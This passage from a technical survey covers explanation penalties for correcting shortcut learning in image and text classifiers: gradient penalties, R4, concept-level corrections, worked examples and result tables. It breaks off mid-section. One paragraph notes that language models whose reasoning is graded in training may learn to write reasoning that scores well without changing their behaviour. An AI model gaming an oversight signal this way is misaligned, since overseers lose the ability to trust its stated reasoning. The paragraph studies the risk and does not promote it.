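A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers turned this one judgement into a mask for every image, covering everything except the leaf. They then penalised gradients with respect to the cells of the last convolutional layer, from which Grad-CAM computes its maps, rather than with respect to pixels. This suits the kind of explanation the expert saw, but it is less precise than penalising pixel gradients because each cell responds to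 a large patch of the image. A cell over the edge of the leaf can still carry information about the agar beside it.

Since every available image had agar in it, they made test images without the shortcut by replacing the background with a uniform average. The accuracies below are averages over the two classes, so guessing would give 50%:

| Test images | Before the correction | After |
|---|---|---|
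| Hyperspectral, unaltered | 99% | 95% |
| Colour, unaltered | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The last two rows matter most because they test the network's behaviour, not just its maps. In the last row, the original network does no better than guessing, while the corrected one keeps most of its accuracy. However, the size of the gain depends heavily on the replacement, and the leaves still came from the same laboratory. The correction also failed for the colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.1 to 1,000 and never got that network to ignore the background completely. They suggest that the infection is easier to detect at wavelengths that the colour images lack, which would leave this network with less information to use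 instead of the background.

They chose $\lambda_1$ by looking at the resulting maps. This is understandable, because accuracy on the unaltered images would have favoured the network that used the agar, but it selects for networks whose explanations look right. The same difficulty affects their test on photographs of animals and buses, where a text tag in the corner identified the horses. After the correction, the maps no longer highlighted the tag, and accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The network may have stopped relying on the tag, or the penalty may also have suppressed something useful.

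### Penalties on other kinds of explanation

Several researchers kept the structure of the loss but replaced the input gradient. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) describes most of these variants.

**CDEP**, by Rieger and colleagues (2020), changes the attribution method. It uses contextual decomposition, which takes the mask as an input and estimates the joint contribution of all the marked features, and training minimises that contribution. Heo and colleagues found that CDEP did worse than the gradient penalty on two datasets and about equally well on a third. However, they used different networks and a different version of Decoy MNIST from Rieger and colleagues, which may explain its worse results.

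**HINT**, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2019, after Grad-CAM, rewards a model for using the right reasons. A person marks the regions that should matter, and the loss grows when the model's ranking of regions conflicts with the person's. Schramowski and colleagues point out that this suits users who are sure of the right reasons. Their plant scientist knew that the agar was a wrong reason, but even experts cannot say what an early infection should look like in an image.

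**RBR** ("right for better reasons"), by Shao and colleagues (2021), builds the penalty from influence functions. Heo and colleagues left RBR out of their comparison because its code was not public and it is hard to reimplement.

Teso and colleagues also list a method by Teso that adds a ranking loss to the training loss, which lets users give partial corrections. A ranking loss depends only on the order of the attributions. It might be zero whenever the animal's attribution is higher than the snow's, so a user could object to the order of two parts without marking up the rest of the photograph.

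### Why a small gradient does not prove independence

Suppose that snow covers a share $s$ of the frame and that the score for "wolf" is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(s-0.5)}}$$

In a photograph full of snow, $s$ is 1 and the score is 0.99995. The score's derivative is $20p(1-p)$, or 0.0009, so a penalty on the squared derivative would be less than one millionth. The penalty is this small even though the classifier depends only on snow, and removing the snow would lower the score to 0.00005.

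The loss of Ross and colleagues happens to catch this case. It uses the summed log-probabilities of both classes, whose derivative is $20(1-2p)$, or about −20 in this photograph. But a network can escape that version too if its score levels off *before* the conversion into a probability. Two hidden units are enough:

$$z=20\max(0,\,s-0.25)-20\max(0,\,s-0.75)-5$$

This score is 5 whenever snow covers at least three quarters of the frame and −5 whenever it covers at most one quarter. In the photograph full of snow, every derivative is zero, so the penalty is zero. Yet removing the snow lowers the probability of "wolf" from 0.993 to 0.007. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary.

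Training can produce such plateaus because the prediction loss rewards the use of snow, while the penalty applies only at the training photographs. A function that is flat at each photograph and steep in between satisfies both. Heo and colleagues showed this with a small network trained on points in a plane, where the vertical coordinate was the shortcut. The decision boundary was vertical near every training point, as it should be, but curved between the points, so the shortcut still affected the classification. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

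Weight decay helps because it limits how quickly a gradient can change. If the derivative is zero at $s=1$ and cannot change by more than $M$ per unit of $s$, the outputs at $s=0$ and $s=1$ differ by at most $M/2$. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1, $M$ must be at most 0.2, but it is about 38 for the first classifier above. Weight decay also smooths the whole model, which weakens its response to the animal. Heo and colleagues prove that in Gaussian processes, a flexible kind of regression model, the output can still shift with the irrelevant feature even when the derivative is zero at every training point, unless the model is very smooth.

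The penalty can also shrink the gradients it targets just by making the model less sensitive to everything. On their version of Decoy MNIST, Heo and colleagues measured gradients in the masked half of each picture. The median was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with one of their own methods. As a proportion of the gradient in the other half, it was 0.26 with the gradient penalty and 0.05 with their method. The absolute values alone are misleading, because they differ by a factor of thousands even though the two networks had almost the same accuracy.

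### Penalising errors on altered inputs

One reply is to change the masked features by a noticeable amount during training and see what happens to the prediction. Heo and colleagues minimise, for each example,

$$\ell\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\bigl(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),y\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss, $m$ is the mask, and $\epsilon\odot m$ is a change that affects only the masked features, none of them by more than $\kappa$. The second term is the loss on the worst such change. A change in output therefore costs little as long as the model stays confident of the right label. This resembles training on counterexamples, except that the program looks for the most damaging copy at every step.

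Finding the worst change exactly is too hard for a deep network, so they tried three approximations:

- **Random noise.** The program averages the loss over several random changes to the masked features.
- **Adversarial search.** It starts from the original and takes seven steps, each in a direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any feature that leaves the permitted range.
- **Interval bounds.** It gives each masked feature a range of values instead of one value, and works out layer by layer what range the output could have. Training then uses the worst end of that range.

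The first two can miss the worst change, while the third always covers it but often overestimates its size. If two hidden units both equal $s$ and the output is their difference, the output is always 0. But if $s$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic treats the two units as varying independently and gives a range of −2 to 2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend interval bounds only for small networks.

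All three approximations work poorly when the mask covers many features. Suppose $D$ masked features each equal the label exactly, while one unmasked feature equals it up to noise with variance $1/K$. Heo and colleagues show that training a linear model with random noise of variance 1 on the masked features gives the unmasked feature a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K=10$, that is 0.91 for a single masked feature and 0.01 for a thousand. The weight drops because the noise averages out over a thousand features, so their mean still predicts the label very well.

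This may be why the methods worked best in combination. In this version of Decoy MNIST, the decoy fills half the picture. Worst-group accuracy, here the accuracy on the digit the network recognised least well, was 46% with the gradient penalty alone, 51% with adversarial search alone, and 96% with both.

### R4: penalising the largest gradient nearby

Ghitu and colleagues keep the gradient penalty but apply it to a whole region around the input. They call their method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons", and its objective is

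$$\ell\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\bigl\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\bigr\|$$

The program looks for the change $\xi$ to the masked features, of size at most $\epsilon$, that makes the masked gradient largest, and penalises the gradient it finds there. For the first snow classifier, with its score of 0.99995 in a photograph full of snow, the two replies give these penalties:

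| How far the snow feature may move | Worst prediction loss (Heo and colleagues) | Largest gradient (R4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 |
| 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |

R4 reacts at shorter distances because the slope becomes steep before the prediction goes wrong. Both penalties miss the problem if the range is too small.

If R4's maximum is small, the masked gradient stays below some small $\delta$ throughout the region. Changing the masked features by at most $\epsilon$ then moves the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$, since the total change is the gradient added up along the way. A small gradient at one point does not guarantee this. Ghitu and colleagues state the looser bound $\delta\epsilon(1+\epsilon/2)$. Their proof, unlike the argument above, assumes that a bound on the gradient also bounds the second derivative, which is false in general. For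 example, the first derivative of $0.001\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 1, but the second reaches 1,000.

R4 also has three versions that approximate the maximum change in the gradient. The sampled version tries random changes to the input and keeps the largest result. The adversarial version searches step by step for the input change that affects the gradient most. The certified version computes an upper bound using interval arithmetic on both the forward and backward passes. Only the certified version can give a guarantee, because the other two underestimate the maximum.

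The formulas that Ghitu and colleagues print for these approximations measure how much the gradient *changes* within the region, whereas the objective concerns how large it is. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the formulas, taken literally, would not penalise it at all, even if it relied entirely on the snow.

### Accuracy of the different penalties

Ghitu and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets, including Decoy MNIST, the sugar beet leaves and ISIC. ISIC is a collection of skin images in which about half of the benign cases contain a coloured patch and none of the cancerous ones do, so an ordinary network learns to treat the patch as a sign that the lesion is benign.

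| Training method | Decoy MNIST, worst group | Sugar beet, worst group | ISIC, worst group | ISIC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22% | 53% | 52% | 82% |
| 2017 loss | 85% | 65% | 63% | 73% |
| Interval bounds plus gradient penalty (Heo and colleagues) | 88% | 76% | 71% | 83% |
| R4, sampled | 89% | 66% | 78% | 87% |
| R4, adversarial | 90% | 79% | 67% | 86% |
| R4, certified | 95% | 82% | 72% | 85% |

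Every penalty raised accuracy on the worst group. The 2017 loss lowered average accuracy by nine points on the skin images, while all versions of R4 raised average accuracy as well. No single version of R4 was best throughout, and some results varied a good deal between training runs. The standard deviation was 29 points for the sampled version on sugar beet and 9 for the certified version on ISIC, so the ranking of the methods on these two datasets is uncertain. As Ghitu and colleagues write it, the 2017 loss in this comparison penalises the gradient of the output rather than that of the summed log-probabilities, which makes it more vulnerable to the plateau in the sigmoid example.

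Averages can also hide that a correction helps one group of images and harms another. In the separate ISIC experiments by Heo and colleagues, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign images without a patch from 56% to 67%, but lowered accuracy on cancerous images from 80% to 63%. A doctor who wanted the network to ignore the patches would be unlikely to accept more missed cancers. Combining the gradient penalty with adversarial search brought both groups to 70%, which still means more missed cancers than before the correction.

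Text requires a different kind of region, because words cannot change by small amounts. Ghitu and colleagues take a list of words known to be spurious, swap those words for one another, and examine the gradients for the resulting texts. They tested this on film reviews, after adding "spielberg" to the start of every positive training review and "jonah" to the start of every negative one. Worst-group accuracy was close to zero with ordinary training, 65% with the 2017 loss and 83% with adversarial R4.

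### Few masks and inaccurate masks

The comparison used all the available masks, but users will supply far fewer. Ghitu and colleagues therefore kept the Decoy MNIST training images and removed some of the masks. The certified version's worst-group accuracy stayed the same until there were no masks left, while the 2017 loss and the interval method of Heo and colleagues quickly got worse. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that masks on 20% of the examples can be enough. On ISIC, too, fewer than half of the images had a mask.

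When Ghitu and colleagues used fewer masks, they also reduced weight decay in proportion. In an earlier trial they had left weight decay unchanged, and the accuracy of every method that used it hardly depended on the number of masks. The older methods' decline may therefore be due partly to weaker weight decay and only partly to the missing masks. Ghitu and colleagues suspect that in much previous work, weight decay did more against the shortcuts than the explanation penalty did, or that the penalty at least would not have worked without it. If so, researchers have attributed to user corrections some of the improvement that came from weight decay, which contains no information from the user. The certified version is an exception on Decoy MNIST, where it used no weight decay.

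Ghitu and colleagues also damaged the masks in four ways. Enlarging them did the most harm, since an oversized mask also penalises features that the model needs. Shifting them slightly or moving them somewhere else also hurt, especially on a dataset with large masks, while shrinking them had little effect on R4. They advise practitioners to prioritise the quality of masks over their number. These results suggest that a user with a marker pen is better off leaving out doubtful areas than circling generously. This probably holds only if the mask still covers part of each cue, because the penalty doesn't directly affect a cue that lies wholly outside it.

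These were artificial errors in masks drawn by a program. People make other mistakes, such as marking the wrong object in every picture. Heo and colleagues left the problem of learning from incomplete explanations to future work.

### What the penalties cost

A plain gradient penalty needs one extra backward pass to the inputs and a more complicated one to the weights. Sampling and adversarial search repeat the gradient calculation for every sample or step. Interval bounds take at most four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass, which is less than a long search takes, but they become too loose to be useful in large networks. Ghitu and colleagues report results for the sampled and adversarial versions on the image network ResNet-18 and the language model BERT, but none for the certified version. Even on small networks, the certified version's accuracy fell quickly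 when they added or removed layers, so each change of architecture may require new settings.

Finding those settings takes additional work. Besides $\lambda$, someone has to choose the size of the region and the amount of weight decay, and the best choice is easy to recognise only with data that lack the shortcut. Heo and colleagues had such data for Decoy MNIST, because they selected their models on pictures in which the decoy pointed to a random wrong digit. A user whose wolves all stand in snow has no such data. She can follow the rule of thumb from Ross and colleagues and balance the two loss terms, or judge by the explanations, as Schramowski and colleagues did.

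## Whether a corrected explanation means a corrected model

A developer who judges a correction by the new explanations relies on a short argument:

1. The explanation reports what the model uses.
2. Training has changed the explanation, which no longer highlights the snow.
3. So the model no longer uses the snow.

The first premise has to hold for the *retrained* model. Evidence that the explanation method was faithful to the original model doesn't establish this, because an explanation penalty can fall either when the network stops using the snow or when it keeps using the snow in a way the method doesn't detect. In the latter case, the second premise holds after training, but the first doesn't because the explanation omits something the model still uses.

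### Two classifiers with the same map

Suppose that the snow $s$ and the animal's shape $a$ can each take any value from −1 to 1, and that every training photograph shows either a wolf in the snow (1, 1) or a husky without snow (−1, −1). Here are three classifiers, where a positive score means "wolf":

- The original computes $4s+2a$.
- The disguised one computes $4g(s)+2a$, where $g(s)$ climbs from −1 to 1 as $s$ goes from −0.5 to 0.5 and is flat everywhere else.
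- The corrected one computes $6a$.

| Classifier | Gradient for the snow, wolf in the snow | Score, wolf in the snow | Score after removing the snow | Probability of "wolf" for a husky in the snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.88 |
| Disguised | 0 | 6 | −2 | 0.88 |
| Corrected | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.002 |

The original, disguised and corrected classifiers all give the wolves in the training data a score of 6 and the huskies a score of −6. The disguised and corrected classifiers therefore have the same prediction loss, and a penalty on the snow's gradient is zero for both. Their gradient maps highlight only the animal, but the disguised classifier makes exactly the same mistakes as the original.

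A clean map can be good evidence that a classifier ignores the snow, but it is weaker evidence once developers have trained the classifier to produce one. Suppose that 50 of 100 classifiers use the snow, and that the explanation method highlights it in 45 of those and in none of the others. Of the 55 classifiers with clean maps, only 5 use the snow. Developers then penalise the other 45 until their maps are clean too. If 15 of these stop using the snow and 30 still use it without their maps showing it, all 100 classifiers have clean maps and 35 of them use the snow. The share of classifiers with clean maps that use the snow has risen from 9% to 35%, although the explanation method is the same.

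Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. Finding out how often a penalty hides a shortcut requires measuring the model's behaviour separately from its explanations.

### An experiment with four measures

Dembinsky and colleagues pasted pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, at random sizes, angles and positions, onto small photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. The network had to name the garment. Three versions of the data added a second cue to the answer: a coloured patch in the top left corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The cue matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. A fourth version had no added cue.

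They trained two kinds of network, a ResNet18 from scratch and a vision transformer that had already learned from ImageNet. Since they had pasted the garments in themselves, they had an exact mask for each. They used the masks in four ways, all taken from an earlier method called VisFIS:

| Objective | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | A copy of the image with an average colour in place of everything except the garment, which the network should still label correctly |
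| Uncertainty | A copy with the garment covered, for which the network should give all ten classes the same probability |
| Invariance | A penalty on the share of the gradient map that lies outside the garment |
| Alignment | A penalty that grows as the gradient map departs from the garment's mask |

Sufficiency is close to CAIPI's counterexamples, except that it replaces all the irrelevant parts at once. Invariance and Alignment are explanation penalties.

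Two of the four measures concern behaviour. The first is accuracy on test images in which the cue is random. The second is accuracy on images that contain only the garment, minus accuracy on images that contain only the cue. The third measure is plausibility, as the share of the attribution that falls on the garment. The fourth is faithfulness, for which Dembinsky and colleagues use the Decaying Degradation Score:

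$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Bigl(1-\frac{k-1}{n}\Bigr)^{3}\,(b_k-t_k)$$

A program erases the image in $n$ steps, usually 5% of the pixels at a time, starting from either the top or the bottom of the explanation's pixel ranking. When it starts at the top, $t_k$ is 1 if the network still gives its original answer after $k$ steps, and 0 otherwise. $b_k$ is the same for starting at the bottom. If the explanation is faithful, erasing the top pixels should change the answer quickly and erasing the bottom ones should not. The cubed factor gives early steps more weight. With twenty steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 0.17.

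Sufficiency improved behaviour most, raising accuracy with random cues by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The gains were clearest for patches and for backgrounds that matched the garment most often. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the garment and so remains in the copy. Invariance and Alignment raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The maps improved most for plain gradients, which the penalties had used, and for the related methods SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Improvements were smaller and less consistent for Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, as one would expect if the penalties had changed the gradients more than the network's use of the cue.

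Neither approach reliably made explanations more faithful. On backgrounds that matched the garment 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved both measures of the ResNet's behaviour, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods. With patches at 95%, combining all four objectives improved accuracy, reliance on the garment and the maps, but faithfulness fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training moved the explanation further towards the garment than it moved the behaviour, which would be a mild case of the disguised classifier.

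Part of the drop has a less worrying explanation. When a network depends on a coloured patch, erasing a few pixels changes its answer, so a map that highlights the patch scores very well. After a successful correction, the evidence is spread over a garment and is harder to rank. Invariance and Alignment on their own even raised the faithfulness of gradient explanations in some settings. The experiment shows that a developer cannot infer the change in behaviour from the improvement in the maps, though it doesn't show that penalties usually make explanations unfaithful.

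The comparison may overstate the benefit of Sufficiency. The test images that contain only the garment look just like the copies used in its training, so familiarity could account for some of the higher accuracy on them. The test with random cues avoids this problem, but according to the main text, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each objective by its accuracy on that same test. That would make every gain look larger than a developer without such data could expect. According to their appendix, they used the validation set instead. If they did use the test, the small gain of 1.6 points is even less impressive, because the penalties had this advantage too.

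The setting is also artificial, with invented shortcuts, perfect masks and no human feedback. Real masks would probably work less well with all four objectives. Both penalties used plain gradients, and another explanation method might have changed behaviour more.

### Better maps without better predictions, and the reverse

The same gap appears with real X-rays. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) set out to show that correcting a network's maps would improve its predictions on new data. They first tried a synthetic task, in which a network had to tell one cross from two while a small box in a corner indicated the answer. On this task, the maps and the predictions improved together.

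They then built two medical datasets with shortcuts. In the first, the network had to detect enlarged hearts, and most of the sick patients came from one hospital in training and from the other in the test. In the second, it had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction the X-rays passed through the patient. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the network scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Overlap is the area shared by the gradient map and the expert's mask, divided by the total area they cover.

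| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 2017 loss (Ross and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The second row comes from networks given only images whose pixels outside the mask had been shuffled. ActDiff penalises the difference between the network's internal responses to the full image and to the shuffled one. GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask.

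On pneumonia, ActDiff gave the best predictions but a slightly worse map than ordinary training, while GradMask gave the best map but predicted no better than guessing. On hearts, the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, but the network with the highest AUC again had a worse map than the uncorrected one. The maps are therefore also unreliable for ruling networks out, and a developer who rejected networks because of them would have thrown out some of the most improved ones.

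Viviano and colleagues suggest that a detector the network learned from pixels inside the mask can also respond to similar patterns outside it. They also suggest that a shortcut may lie inside the mask, since a hospital's equipment, for instance, can affect every pixel. They caution that their datasets were small and that the shifts between training and test data were large.

In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six ways of using corrections and measured how much of the shortcut's area each explanation highlighted. One method, HINT, rewards a network for using the right region. On images of digits with decoy squares, it raised accuracy from 79% to 97% even though the explanation got worse, with Grad-CAM's highlighting of the squares rising from 39% to 47%. On images of clothing with the same squares, the explanation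 improved, with the highlighting falling from 35% to 28%, but accuracy stayed at 58%.

Friedrich and colleagues' results on skin images are harder to interpret. A penalty on Grad-CAM maps reduced the highlighting of the coloured patches from 35% to 1%, but accuracy stayed at 88%. They take the better maps as proof that the method works even when accuracy does not improve, but this assumes that a corrected explanation means a corrected model. The unchanged accuracy does not prove that the method failed either. They had removed every image with a patch from the test set, so no patch could mislead the network there. Testing the network on images with a patch pasted next to a cancerous lesion would have been more informative.

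Correcting one shortcut can also bring out another. After the 2017 loss discouraged the model from using the patches, the maps for skin images highlighted dark corners, a cue Friedrich and colleagues had not known about. A user could correct that too, but only if she checks the maps again after the first correction.

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap in its tests. The team selected 1,830 photographs, each of one person, labelled them male or female, and used outlines of the people as simulated corrections. They tried 22 combinations of CAIPI, the 2017 loss and other settings. The overlap between the explanation and the person rose in 18 of them, but accuracy fell in 20. The combination with the greatest overlap raised it from 0.32 to 0.50 and lowered accuracy from 75%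 to 66%.

Lower accuracy could be a sign that the correction worked. If the network had been using sports equipment or kitchens to guess a person's gender, giving this up would make it less accurate on ordinary photographs. It could equally have lost useful information. Testing it on photographs that contradict the stereotypes would distinguish these possibilities, but the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones. Satriani and colleagues also report fairer errors, since women's share of the mistakes fell from 54% to 52% in that setting. But the total number of mistakes rose by about a third, so the network misclassified both women and men more often. The outlines also included people's clothes, so a network could rely on stereotypes about clothing and still produce a perfect map.

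### Whether R4 is an exception

R4, the penalty on the largest gradient near each training image, raised accuracy on the worst group by much more than 1.6 points. Some of the evidence for it comes from the network's behaviour rather than from explanation maps. Ghitu and colleagues took ImageNet photographs with masks for irrelevant regions, altered the object and those regions, and compared the network's sensitivity to each. This measure of reliance on the object rose from 48 with ordinary training to 69 with the adversarial version of R4, while accuracy stayed at 99%.

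The penalties differ in two respects. R4 covers a region around each image, so it can detect the slope hidden between the disguised classifier's training photographs if the region is large enough. Invariance and Alignment cover only the image itself. They also act on shares of the attribution, while R4 acts on the size of the gradient. A network can reduce the snow's share by reacting more strongly to tiny changes in the animal, without reacting any less to the snow. Penalties on size can instead make the whole network less responsive. Ghitu and colleagues found this with the 2017 loss on skin images, where the gradients in the masked region were the most stable of any method, but the network had learned poorly from the rest of the image too.

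The difference in penalties can't be the whole explanation, because in the tests by Ghitu and colleagues even the 2017 loss, which works on single images, greatly improved the worst group on Decoy MNIST. The tasks probably matter too. The decoys in those digits always match the label during training, so ordinary training does little to make the network use anything else. In the clothing experiment, even the strongest cue was wrong in about 1,000 of the 20,000 training images. Those images already teach the network something about the garment, so a correction has less to add. Worst-group accuracy is also more sensitive than an average over all test images.

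The two studies don't contradict each other, because Dembinsky and colleagues did not test R4, and Ghitu and colleagues did not test a cue like the tint. R4 might do better than Invariance on the patches and backgrounds, but it would do poorly on the tint, because a mask that covered the tint would also cover the garment.

### Annotations with a causal basis

Dembinsky and colleagues say explanation penalties can work if the annotation reflects what causes the label, so they do not regard their results as a general argument against such penalties. They cite a network that locates the tips of cracks in a material. Its target explanation came from the physical stress field around the crack rather than from an outline that looked sensible to a person.

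This addresses one weakness of human masks, which may be too coarse or mark evidence that a network cannot use. A detailed physical target is probably also harder to match by accident than a yes-or-no mask. But it doesn't restore the first premise. In the wolf example, the user's mask is causally correct, since snow does not make an animal a wolf, yet the disguised classifier satisfies it perfectly.

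Language models raise the same problem when automated graders score their written reasoning during training, because a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well without changing what it does. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI describes a practice of keeping that reasoning from automated graders. However, Redwood Research notes in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that graders did see the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models.

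### Tests of behaviour

**Shifted data.** The most direct test uses correctly labelled cases in which the shortcut no longer matches the label, such as huskies in the snow and wolves on grass. The disguised classifier fails this test. Viviano and colleagues also recommend using such data to choose the strength of the penalty, and point out that the developer doesn't need to know what the shortcut is if she can get images from a different environment. When their validation images had the same skew as the training images and they set the strength to 1, every pneumonia network did worse than guessing on the shifted test. The developer should keep some of the shifted images out of this tuning, or the final result will be too optimistic.

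A gain on shifted data shows that the model's behaviour has changed, but not that the user's correction changed it. Friedrich and colleagues checked the cause by giving each method masks that covered neither the digit nor the decoy. With these meaningless corrections, CDEP still gained 17.8 points on the digits, almost as much as the 18.2 it gained with correct ones. The 2017 loss gained 3.3 points instead of 19.9, and counterexamples gained 0.3 instead of 20. Most of CDEP's improvement evidently came from something other than the content of the feedback.

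A developer can test the network on inputs that contain only the shortcut. Given snow without an animal ($s=1$, $a=0$), the original and disguised classifiers both give "wolf" a probability of 0.98, while the corrected one gives 0.5. She has to remove the object without leaving its outline, since a wolf-shaped hole would still reveal the answer. Dembinsky and colleagues filled the hole with the average colour for this test, and in training covered the garment with a disc. Such pictures are unlike anything in the training data, so a single odd answer is weak evidence, and it is better to compare accuracy over many of them with chance. The test also misses a classifier that needs both the animal and the snow. Pictures of the animal alone would expose it.

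An explanation method that training did not use can reveal a disguised classifier. For the wolf in the snow, Integrated Gradients with the baseline (−1, −1) gives the snow 8 and the animal 4 in both the original and the disguised classifier, so it reveals the disguise. SmoothGrad might not, because it averages gradients from nearby points, where the disguised classifier is just as flat. The method used for checking should therefore work differently from the one used in training, for instance by removing parts of the image.

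This test can also raise false alarms. On images of clothing with decoy squares, the 2017 loss brought accuracy up to 89%, the same as for a network that had never seen a decoy. Plain gradients no longer highlighted the squares, but LIME still highlighted 27% of their area. The measure counts every pixel above a threshold, however little it affects the answer, so some of this highlighting may reflect LIME's errors or an influence too weak to matter. A developer who sees such highlighting should run the other two tests before correcting the network again.

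## How far one correction should reach

Suppose a user crosses out the snow behind a wolf in one photograph, and tests confirm that this snow no longer affects the classifier's answer. She probably wanted the correction to apply more widely. Her mark could mean that the classifier should ignore these pixels in this photograph, this region in every photograph, or snow wherever it appears. The mark looks the same in all three cases, so whoever writes the training program decides which one it means.

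### Three readings of "ignore the snow"

A training set might contain 100 photographs of wolves. Snow covers the bottom third of 80 photographs, 15 have snow only on mountains near the top, and 5 have no snow. The user crosses out the bottom third of one photograph.

| Reading | What the learner receives | Photographs whose snow it covers | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| These pixels in this photograph | One irrelevance mask, or a few counterexamples | 1 | The classifier may keep using the snow in the other 94. |
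| This region in every photograph | The same mask for all 100 photographs | 80 | The mask hides legs and paws, and misses the mountains. |
| Snow wherever it appears | A rule about snow, plus some way of finding it | 95 | The program may mistake other things for snow, and snow may be good evidence elsewhere. |

A mask on one photograph can change a model's predictions on others, because the model uses the same weights for every input. If a linear classifier has a single weight for snow, penalizing its use in one photograph lowers that weight for all of them. A deep network may have separate detectors for sunlit snow, snow in shadow and snow on branches, and the penalty may change only those that responded to the masked photograph. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, call pixel masks inherently local, because a mask that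 separates the object from the background in one image generally doesn't fit another. They argue that, with complex networks, users have to annotate many images before they see any benefit.

Applying one region to every photograph works for artefacts that stay in the same place, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of its X-rays, but not for wolves, which move around the frame. The plant scientist's judgement about the agar could be applied to all the leaf images only because each image had its own mask, which followed the outline of the leaf.

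Applying a general rule about snow to photographs requires a way to find snow in them, so somebody has to supply or train a detector. Text is trivial by comparison because a program can search for a word, although the search ignores meaning. Deleting "Host" from the newsgroup posts removed it from the message headers, but also from passages where it meant the communion wafer.

The rule can also reach too far. Bontempelli and colleagues note that snow may be useful for recognising a class such as "winter" even if it is irrelevant for "dog" or "wolf", so their program lets users restrict a correction to one class. Even within one class, a correction can be too broad. Suppose a road authority's classifier sorts camera pictures into "blocked" and "passable". Let $r$ be 1 if there is snow on the road and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be the same for the fields beside it. The classifier answers "blocked"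 whenever $3r+3f-2$ is positive. For a cleared road between snowy fields the score is 1, so the classifier wrongly answers "blocked", and a user crosses out the fields. If the correction applies only to snow on the fields, the score becomes $3r-2$ and the classifier is right every time. If it applies to all snow, the score is always −2, and the classifier labels even a road buried in snow "passable".

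### The red sports car

To state a rule about snow, the user and the program need a term that both apply to the same things. A highlighted region doesn't provide one. If the task is to recognise sports cars, three different classifiers could all produce a map that highlights the red sports car in the example from Teso and colleagues:

| What the classifier responds to | Blue sports car | Red family car | Red barn |
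|---|---|---|---|
| The colour red | No (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |
| The presence of a car | Yes | Yes (wrong) | No |
| The shape of a sports car | Yes | No | No |

A user who sees the car highlighted will probably approve, whichever of the three she has. If she suspects that the classifier relies on colour, she can only cross out the car, and those pixels also contain its shape. CAIPI could repaint the car instead of erasing it, but someone would first have to specify in the program that her objection is to the colour. Teso and colleagues say that perhaps the most critical requirement of this kind of interaction is that explanations mean the same thing to the user and the machine.

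*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) demonstrates the problem on handwritten digits whose colour matches their class in the training set but not in the test set. A convolutional network classified 100% of the training digits correctly but only 23% of the test digits. When it mistook a zero for a nine, the Grad-CAM map highlighted the zero, which is where a person would have looked.

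### Correcting concepts instead of pixels

Stammer and colleagues therefore let the user correct attributes such as colour and size directly. They built CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. In the three-class version, a scene belongs to class 1 if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training scenes, but its colour is random in the test scenes. Class 2 has a small sphere and a small metal cube, and in training the sphere is always metal too. Class 3 has no such shortcut. Each class has 3,000 training images and 750 test images.

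One neuro-symbolic classifier combines neural networks with a symbolic description that people can read. One module turns the image into a table with a row for each object and columns for its shape, size, material, colour and position. A second module predicts the class from the table. Integrated Gradients then gives each entry in the table an attribution, so the explanation can show, for example, that a cube's grey colour influenced the prediction. The user marks the entries that should or should not matter, and a penalty during training discourages attributions that disagree with those marks.

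For comparison, they trained an ordinary convolutional network with pixel masks that outlined the relevant objects. A program simulated the user in both cases. These are the accuracies on test scenes without the shortcut:

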